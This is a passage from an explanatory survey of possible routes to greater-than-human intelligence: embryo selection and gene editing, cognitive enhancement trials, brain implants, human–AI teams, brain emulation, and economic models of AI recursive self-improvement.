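| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

They did not model intelligence, though they think editing might one day change it on a large scale. Some of the largest effects in their model depend on uncommon, strongly protective variants. They predict that five such edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. Researchers have found no common variants that raise intelligence by nearly as much.

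Visscher and colleagues note that single variants typically change a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. If each unfavourable copy lowered IQ by the full 0.15 points, and an average embryo carried one at each edited site, a hundred correct edits would add 15 points and a thousand would add 150. The 150-point gain, ten standard deviations, depends on the same doubtful assumption as Hsu's extrapolation, that the effects would keep adding up.

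To edit embryos usefully, researchers would have to know which variants to change. A genome-wide study narrows an effect down to a stretch of DNA in which several variants are usually inherited together, and changing the wrong one does nothing useful. Visscher and colleagues write that very few causal variants for common diseases are known with certainty. If two edits in ten changed the wrong variant, a trait such as intelligence would lose about a fifth of its expected gain, but the predicted reduction in disease risk can shrink far more. In their model of coronary artery disease, misidentifying the two most important variants cuts the reduction in risk from 32-fold to under 10-fold. Embryo selection avoids this problem because it keeps whole stretches of DNA, including the causal variants.

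The editing would then have to be extremely accurate. According to *At meeting on guardrails for gene editing of human embryos* (2025), Keith Joung, who first showed in zebrafish that CRISPR could cut DNA inside an embryo, was also among the first to find that it sometimes cuts in the wrong place. If each edit has a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that a hundred edits all do no harm is about 37%, and for a thousand edits it is about one in 23,000. For a 90% chance of making a thousand edits without harm, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 9,500.

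Laboratories could check for such errors if they edited stem cells first. They would grow colonies from the edited cells, read each colony's DNA, discard the faulty ones, and make several rounds of edits on the best. But they would then have to turn the chosen cells into eggs or sperm, an unsolved step that also holds up repeated selection. And although they could check whether the DNA sequence was as intended, they could not predict from it how a brain with a thousand unusual changes would develop.

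Visscher and colleagues think that in about 30 years it might be technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of disease variants. They base this partly on the speed of recent progress. Researchers first reported CRISPR editing in 2012, regulators have since approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, and engineered versions of CRISPR can already make dozens of separate edits. In the sickle cell treatment, doctors remove blood stem cells from the patient and return them after a laboratory has edited them. The patient's children do not inherit the changes. Doctors cannot remove and return an adult's brain cells in this way, which is one reason editing for intelligence would probably have to start with an embryo, an egg or a sperm cell.

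### Companies and laws

Parents can already buy the simplest of these methods. EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*, a guide for fertility patients, says that Genomic Prediction launched the first commercial service in 2019 and that about 150 clinics offer it. Genomic Prediction combines the risks of several diseases into one health score. Orchid Health reads almost the whole genome of each embryo and concentrates on preventing disease, while Herasight also sells predictions of cognitive ability. The guide is a secondary source, and it describes what the companies offer without showing that the products work.

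*Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 medical review, describes screening of this kind as still experimental, with most evidence coming from models and little from the children themselves. Evidence from children is hard to get for intelligence because those born after the first screenings are still young. Live Science reported in February 2026 that there was no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company may use it to choose embryos. Companies were under little pressure to disclose the research behind their services and faced few consequences for misleading advertisements.

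Laws on embryo testing vary from country to country. When Karavani and colleagues surveyed them in 2019, much of Europe allowed testing only where there was a high risk of a serious medical condition, and Britain had an official list of permitted conditions. Israel and China did not allow selection for traits such as intelligence. The United States did not regulate the uses of embryo testing, so companies could offer it for any trait. In a 2024 American survey, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, about 80% of respondents approved of screening for cancer or heart disease, but support for trait screening was lower.

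Heritable editing faces much stricter rules. More than 30 countries have laws or regulations against altering the human germline, the DNA that passes to later generations, according to an editorial by the embryo researcher Shoukhrat Mitalipov and two co-authors, quoted in Medical Xpress (2019). China was already one of them when He edited the twins, so a ban does not always prevent attempts. Public opinion might change the rules. Visscher and colleagues cite an international survey in which opinion in most countries was strongly against editing embryos for intelligence, but 64% of respondents in India were in favour.

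### Side effects, consent and inequality

Embryo selection and gene editing could have side effects, as breeding can. Karavani and colleagues point out that variants linked to higher intelligence are also linked, on average, to a higher risk of autism and anorexia. In response, the company paper presents data on several thousand American children aged nine and ten. Those with higher scores tended to have fewer attention problems and fewer psychotic-like symptoms, and they did not have significantly more autistic traits. This is reassuring about a gain of a few points, but the data only cover children with scores in the normal range. Most of the comparisons were also between children from different families, so some of the apparent benefit may come from better homes.

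For large changes, Visscher and colleagues suggest the more cautious approach of allowing only combinations of variants that already occur in living people. Ten variants that protect against Alzheimer's disease occur together in about one person in two billion, so a few people may already have them all. This rule would make editing safer, but it would also prevent editing from producing a superintelligence, since no living person is one. Going further would require trying combinations that have never occurred in a human.

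A child can't consent to embryo selection or gene editing. One reply is that no child consents to the genes it is born with, and natural reproduction also creates untested combinations. This reply is fairly strong for embryo selection, because every embryo is an ordinary mixture of the parents' DNA, and a child has little reason to complain of being chosen when it would otherwise never have existed. The reply is weaker for editing, because a mistake could injure someone who would otherwise have been healthy, and could pass to that person's children. Visscher and colleagues say that any use of editing must rest on rigorous safety data. Animal experiments could supply some of that data, but they can't show how a human mind would develop, so the first edited children would still be experimental subjects.

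One objection is that inequality would grow because rich parents would buy genetic advantages that their descendants then inherit. Visscher and colleagues modelled inequality in disease risk using the Gini index, which is zero when everyone faces the same risk and rises as risk becomes more concentrated. Inequality increased when a small part of the population had edited genomes, and fell below its original level only after more than half did. They reply that governments could pay for editing and offer it first to the people who are worst off. But editing requires IVF, and they think it unlikely that most births will ever involve it, so even a generous public programme might never edit enough genomes to reduce inequality. They also warn that countries might permit editing of traits such as intelligence mainly for fear of falling behind others.

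## What trials and prototypes show about enhancing and copying brains

Embryo selection and gene editing cannot help people already alive. Teachers, doctors and engineers have tried many other ways to raise mental ability after birth, and researchers have tested several on large numbers of people. They usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. On an IQ scale, an effect size of 0.1 equals 1.5 points.

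### Schooling and iodine

Going to school raises IQ scores. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found a gain of about 1 to 5 points for each extra year. Researchers can't make randomly chosen children miss a year of school, so they look for events that have the same effect. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, but some areas changed much earlier than others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a comparison of over 100,000 young men from these areas, in which a year of school added 3.7 IQ points at age 19.

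The gain from each extra year of education shrinks at later stages. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites gains of 5.23 IQ points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education, but gives reason to doubt the last figure. Studies of university students compare people who had the same test score when they were younger. Because test scores are noisy, those who went on to university were probably already a little more able than their early scores suggested, which would account for some of their later lead. Even if every further year did add 1.2 points, ten more years would add only 12.

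Some of the gain could also be in things that schools teach directly, such as vocabulary. But not all of it can be, because Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that school also improved working memory and reasoning in 6,567 children aged nine to eleven. Two years of school made more difference than the children's polygenic scores did.

Iodine shows how much a cheap treatment can do for people with a deficiency. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and too little of these hormones during development causes lasting harm to the brain. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* lists three earlier meta-analyses in which people in iodine-deficient populations scored 8 to 13.5 IQ points lower than others. Many of the underlying studies compared different villages, which also differ in ways other than iodine.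 The review found only two randomised trials in young children and at first reported an effect size of 0.68, or about 10 points. Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2014), in *Correction*, reduced this to 0.48, or about 7 points, because they had used a standard error instead of a standard deviation.

Milder iodine shortages seem to matter less. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* describes the trials in mildly or moderately deficient pregnant women as inconclusive. *Diet and the Developing Brain* reports that iodine may raise deficient teenagers' scores on nonverbal tests but does little for their memory or attention. Extra iodine doesn't help a child who already gets enough, and a large excess can harm the thyroid.

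A treatment can raise the average score in a trial either by repairing a deficit or by improving healthy brains. These effects can look the same, but only the second could take anyone beyond the normal human range.

### Drugs, training and electric currents

The best-known candidate for improving healthy brains is methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin for attention disorders. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which the drug had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or planning and self-control. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* tested a range of doses and found no effect on any mental ability, although the volunteers felt better. Many of them had scored close to full marks on the attention tests, so these could hardly have detected an improvement. *Pills or Push-Ups?*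 quotes a much more favourable estimate for methylphenidate, an effect size of 1.4, but still concludes that such drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

Brain training mostly improves performance on the tasks people practise and has little effect on other abilities. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies in which people practised holding information in mind for a short time. They improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the practised tasks, 0.3 on other memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on average in reasoning, vocabulary, reading and arithmetic. *Cognitive Training* pools 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, of training that included music lessons, chess and video games. Any benefit to unrelated abilities was negligible, and it disappeared after the researchers allowed for placebo effects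 and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people aged 18 to 40 trained online for six weeks and then scored higher on several intelligence tests than they had before. People who trained on something else or did not train at all also improved, because everyone had already taken the tests once. A training company that saw only the first group's gains could sincerely believe its product works.

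Weak electric currents through the scalp may do slightly more. Lee, Lee and Kang (2023), in *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults*, found small positive average effects across 56 studies of alternating current. But *Amplitude of Intracranial Induced Electric Fields Does Not Linearly Decrease with Age* cites evidence that only about half of the findings on such currents and mental tasks replicate.

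### What implants read and write

A brain implant might achieve more than a drug because it connects the brain to a machine that can keep improving. Most current implants only read brain activity. A surgeon places electrodes on or in the areas that control movement, and the patient tries to speak or move a hand. Software trained to match patterns of nerve signals to sounds or movements turns the signals into words or cursor movements. A language model then corrects unlikely words.

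Writing to the brain is cruder than reading from it. Doctors use deep brain stimulation to treat diseases such as Parkinson's, and cochlear implants give deaf people useful hearing. But according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, speech implants still send no signals back to the user's brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that after decades of efforts to restore sight by stimulating the eye's surviving nerve cells, all the patients remained legally blind and the main companies had closed.

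Reading signals from the brain has improved quickly. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He wrote almost two million words with it and kept a full-time job. The next table compares his speed with other implants and with ordinary speech and typing, using figures from Zheng and Meister, the review of implants, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* and *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

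| Method | Words a minute | Accuracy or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | Healthy users |
| Speech implant | 62 | 24% of words wrong, vocabulary of 125,000 |
| Speech implant | 78 | 25% of words wrong, vocabulary of 1,024 |
| Speech implant | 91 | Choosing among 50 set phrases |
| The same implant | 47.5 | Vocabulary of 1,024 |
| Speech implant at home | 56 | Over 99% right in formal tests, vocabulary of 125,000 |
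| Expert typing | 120 | Healthy users |
| Conversation | 160 | Healthy speakers |

Words per minute can be a misleading measure of communication. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) points out that picking the right word from a list of ten conveys much less information than picking it from a list of a thousand. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A choice among ten equally likely words conveys log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 3.3 bits, and a choice among a thousand conveys about 10. Choosing one of 50 set phrases conveys at most 5.6 bits, however many words the phrase contains.

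Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, has larger ambitions. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relays the company's own figures, reports that 21 people had its implant by January 2026 and that several could control a cursor as fast as a healthy person with a mouse. In autumn 2026 the company claimed 75 words a minute for its speech device, and Musk promised that within a few years output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing". El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that the prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification. Even if the claimed speed is right, it is less than half that of conversation. So far these devices have restored some of the abilities that paralysed people had lost, which is very valuable, but they have not enabled anyone to exceed what a healthy person can do by speaking or using their hands.

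### Ten bits a second

Musk wants faster implants because he thinks people have a "bandwidth problem", with a quick mind stuck behind slow fingers. Zheng and Meister argue that the mind is slow too. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so an expert typist who writes 120 words of five characters a minute produces

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

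Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities, mostly between 5 and 50 bits a second. The eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them. The researchers predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through any implant, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

All these people were using their hands, mouths or eyes, which an implant could bypass. Zheng and Meister have some evidence that slow muscles were probably not what limited them. In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, competitors study a scrambled cube and then solve it without seeing it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so someone who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second, before making any turns. If slow hands were the limit, competitors should need far less time to study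 the cube than to turn it, but they tend to divide their time about equally. The information still came in through the eyes, however, so this doesn't rule out a limit there.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans that nobody has measured, but doubts that an implant could turn it into faster communication. While somebody chooses what to say, several words may be active in the brain, most of which the person will reject. An implant that sent them all would be faster only because it sent words the person had not chosen. The person still has to decide which words to send, and adding electrodes does not speed up that decision. Jiang also doubts that anyone could upload a physical skill. Riding a bicycle depends on one person's muscles, balance and reflexes, so a pattern copied from another rider's brain would not fit.

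Other neuroscientists disagree about how far the limit extends. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". Britton Sauerbrei called the findings airtight for conscious tasks, but thought that unconscious ones such as walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

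*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics, largely accepts the limit, though Angle has a commercial reason to reject it. He concludes that it undermines the hope of transcending human limits by connecting brains to computers. He still defends high-capacity implants, because an implant has to record many neurons to detect one simple decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He adds that blind people want to see their children's faces, not hear a description of them.

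People could get excellent advice even over a slow connection. A chess position usually offers about thirty legal moves, so a program can make a beginner play like a champion by sending about five bits a move. But then the program is working out the moves, and it can send them without an implant.

### People working with AI

If a person and a machine together always did better than the machine alone, people could stay ahead of improving machines by using them. To test this idea, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

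| Comparison | Effect size for the combination |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI clearly helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The difference between the last two rows matters most for superintelligence. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. When the same researchers had them tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

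These averages come mostly from tasks where the choice was between fixed options. In tasks where people wrote or designed something, the combination of people and AI seemed to have an advantage (+0.19), but the result was not statistically significant. The experiments left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone. They are also more than three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Better AI moves more tasks into the last row of the table, unless people find a better way of dividing the work.

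Chess has already gone through this change. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner is more likely to worsen their moves than improve them.

### From a brain to a program

Brain emulation would start from a human being but run without the biological brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original, down to a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style perfectly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood holiday the diary left out. An emulation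 of her would either remember the holiday or know that it didn't.

The work would have three stages.

1. While the animal is alive, researchers record how its neurons behave.
2. After death they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
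3. Programmers build a model from the map, adjust it until it matches the recordings, and give it a real or simulated body.

The second stage, mapping the connections between neurons, has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete connectomes of adult fruit flies of both sexes. Models built on the female fly's map correctly predicted how some circuits behave when the fly feeds or grooms itself. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are harder to trace.

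Work on mammals was at a much earlier stage in autumn 2025. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covered one cubic millimetre, roughly 0.2% of the brain, and included about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Teams were aiming to map ten times as much. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, the capacity of a hundred million 20-terabyte disks, although compression could shrink them by a factor of up to 128.

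Recording a brain's activity may be harder still, because it has to be done while the brain is alive, whereas a microscope can spend years scanning a dead one. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, around 1% of its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

### Why a map of the worm is not a worm

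Nobody has built an emulation that reproduces everything the worm *C. elegans* does through the same mechanisms, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Programmers have put models of its nervous system into simulated bodies, which reproduce some simple behaviour.

The main problem is that a wiring map shows which cells are connected but gives little information about how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or quiets the next cell. Researchers have to work these out from recordings, which so far cover only about half of the worm's neurons at a time. Suppose two cells with unknown strengths *x* and *y* always act on a third together, and their combined effect is 10. Then *x* + *y* = 10, so the strengths could be 3 and 7, or 5 and 5. A model with the wrong pair will match the recording but make wrong predictions when only one of the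 cells is active. Researchers could find the correct strengths by using light to switch single neurons on and off, and some have proposed doing this throughout the worm's nervous system.

The map also omits chemicals that drift between cells and change how whole circuits behave, and most models omit them too. Maps and recordings usually come from different animals. Researchers have not agreed on which tests a faithful emulation should pass.

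All this is strong evidence that even a very detailed scan would not be enough to emulate a brain. It is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Zanichelli's team proposes to learn from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then to apply those rules to brains that nobody can fully record. The plan depends on the same rules holding in the human cortex, and nobody will know whether they do until someone tries it.

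### Copies and speed

Unlike any other kind of enhanced human, a working emulation would be a file that could be copied. Zheng and Meister estimate that the strengths of all the connections in a human brain would take up about 50 terabytes. A computer could send that much data in about 11 hours at 10 gigabits a second. Recording which cells each connection joins might take ten times as much space, but copying an emulation of an experienced scientist would still take only days.

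Each copy would need its own hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If a human neuron needed no more, a whole brain would require 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, about as much as 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025 hold. Moving data between so many chips is slow, so the first human emulation might well think more slowly than the original brain.

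Unlike an implant, faster hardware would then speed up the whole mind, including the part that limits people to about 10 bits a second. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would handle about 10,000 bits a second, if its simulated senses kept pace. It could also work on better chips and emulation software, and each improvement would help it make the next. The human route would then be a form of recursive self-improvement, and the emulation would face the same diminishing returns as any other AI system.

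Running an emulation faster or copying it would not by itself make it a better kind of mind than the person it came from. Somebody would have to change it, perhaps by adding neurons or altering how they learn. Finding out what the new mind could do would take about 22 hours at ten thousand times normal speed, compared with about 25 years in a biological human. Most of the early attempts would probably produce damaged minds, which might be able to suffer.

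## Mathematical models of self-improving machines

A machine that improves its own software, whether it began as a scanned brain or a trained network, will keep getting better only if each improvement helps enough with the next one. In 2013 Yudkowsky made this the central question about an intelligence explosion. He asked how much a system gains by using its thinking to improve its hardware and algorithms, which it then uses for more thinking, and he called this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Others have since written equations for these returns, and economists have begun to estimate the values in those equations.

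### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky starts with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to less than one. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi raised the average to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If all of them had come out at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. The example shows that growth depends both on how much each round produces and on how long a round takes, though Yudkowsky does not offer it as evidence about AI.

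For AI, he calls a return below one an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose improvement rises only with the base-10 logarithm of the work invested, so that a million units of work yield six units of improvement. If the machine adds those six units to its next million units of work, the next improvement is about 6.000003 units, so it gains almost nothing by working on itself.

A return slightly above one gives "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and it already includes many intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. On this view, AI systems would join the economy and gradually raise its growth rate. Any single system would contribute little compared with billions of people, so most progress in AI would come from the economy as a whole. Yudkowsky attributes this position to Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.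 The growth could still be startling. Hanson predicted in 1998 that the time the world economy takes to double would fall to between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky defends the third case, the explosion. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge, speed up or rewrite. An AI could do all three to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

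Hanson doubts that progress comes in such large pieces. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few bigger ones, and that citations show no academic field advancing in big jumps. If AI research is similar, this supports his view that no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest. The same pattern is a weaker reason to doubt fast growth overall, because thousands of small improvements can also arrive quickly.

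### The standard equation

To make the three cases precise, let *A* be some measure of an AI system's ability. The usual model assumes that the rate of improvement depends on the ability already reached:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

The constant *k* sets the pace, and the exponent *r* determines the kind of growth. If *r* is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity at the time

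*t*\* = 1 / (*k*(*r* − 1)*A*<sub>0</sub><sup>*r* − 1</sup>),

where *A*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value. The next table compares three systems that all start at 1 and initially improve at a rate of 50% a year.

| Year | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

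After a year the three systems differ by less than 15%, a gap that rough measurements of AI could easily miss. Small differences in the exponent also have large effects. With *r* at 1.05 instead of 1.5, the system would not reach infinity until year 40.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. Something will stop the real process first, just as a shortage of food stops rabbits from multiplying exponentially forever. But the equation could still describe most of the rise correctly.

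### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The parameter *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or spending time on coordination. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster. The parameter *β* accounts for fishing out, the tendency of researchers to find the easy ideas first. If *β* is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth rate once the level of technology has quadrupled.

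With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so progress slows down. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to growth in the number of researchers.

AI could supply that growth by itself. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software, so that a fixed amount of computing power *C* does *CA* units of research work. If AI does all the research, then *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

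d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup> = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 + *λ* − *β*</sup>.

Since *C* is constant, this is the standard equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if the extra AI labour more than makes up for the harder problems. For example, with *λ* at 0.6, *r* is 1.1 if *β* is 0.5 and 0.9 if *β* is 0.7.

Researchers can estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* from historical data. When research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as effort. This ratio is the return to research, and it exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does.

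*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from such evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up AI progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) works out the details. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the efficiency of training computer vision models doubled 1.4 times whenever research effort doubled, then adjusts that estimate for the ways automated research would differ.

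| Reason for the adjustment | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns would have worsened by the time AI did all the research | 1.2 |

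Their final estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they give a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate, at least at first. The estimate is fragile because it depends on an adjustment for more capable models, which rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be well below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that such estimates rest on weak data and on models that may have the wrong form. They find the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but very uncertain. A reader of their essay suggested instead studying the tasks that AI would have to take over and what prevents it from doing them.

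### What happens after full automation

Davidson and Houlden simulate an AI company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to improve only about eight times as fast at first. The AI researchers would get in each other's way and have to share computers for experiments. In this model, research needs both thinking and experiments, so extra labour has less effect than in Jones's equation. With the central values, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%.

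A return to research of 1.2 then corresponds to an exponent of about 1.05, just above the threshold. Software now doubles in efficiency about every three months. At eight times that speed, it would double in about 11 days, and each doubling would take about 3% less time than the one before. If nothing changed, software would become infinitely efficient in about eleven months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this result by assuming that the return falls steadily with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. Starting from 1.2, the return falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. After that, progress slows, but for a long time it stays much faster than it was with human researchers.

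They place the ceiling between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first fully automated system. Part of this range comes from comparing AI with the human brain, which may need between a hundred and a million times less computation to learn. The rest comes from ways to improve on human learning, such as giving the learner better material and more of it. They call this the most uncertain part of the model. Running the simulation with many different values, they find

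- a probability of about 60% that the company would achieve more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and
- a probability of about 20% that it would achieve more than ten years' worth.

Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. The simulation does show how an explosion could happen but not last long. If software has a ceiling, even a return above 1 leads to only a limited burst.

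### How strong the loop is now

The work is not yet fully automated. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as a growth rate that keeps rising even if human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity in finite time.

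Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop that runs through algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when less computing power is needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Higher efficiency produces more capable models, which help researchers raise efficiency further. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of three of these elasticities.

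- The return to research compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this elasticity is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency comes from Epoch's data. A model's ECI, its combined score on many benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points when training uses *e* (about 2.7) times as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in efficiency helps as much as the same gain in computing power, and they count each ECI point as an equal proportional step in capability, so this elasticity is 6.5.
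- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done when the models improve by one ECI point. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Writing *x* for the unknown response of research effort gives

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* > 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

If the return to research is 1, a model one ECI point better has to raise research productivity by about 15% to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. A 15% rise in efficiency raises the next model's score by about one point, but it also uses up the easiest improvements, so researchers need 15% more effort to maintain the growth rate. If the better model supplies more than that, growth speeds up, and if it supplies less, growth slows down unless somebody adds more people or computers.

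For a rough estimate of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the beginning of that period, researchers had no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is

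ln 4/16 = 0.087,

or about 9% a point. To meet the 15% threshold over the same period, the engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because the engineers estimated it themselves. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is only about 4% a point. Research also depends on experiments, not just on how fast engineers work. All this suggests the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself over that period.

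The threshold is much less certain than it looks, however, because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training large models to 10 times a year for the whole process. If research effort still triples each year, the slower figure raises the threshold to about 18% a point. The faster one lowers it to about 7%, which the estimate of 9% would exceed. Research effort may also be growing faster than before, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency growth did not speed up to match, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

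The response to each ECI point is probably rising as well. Cunningham and colleagues observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points does not show this difference, and the latest point may produce a larger response than the first. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

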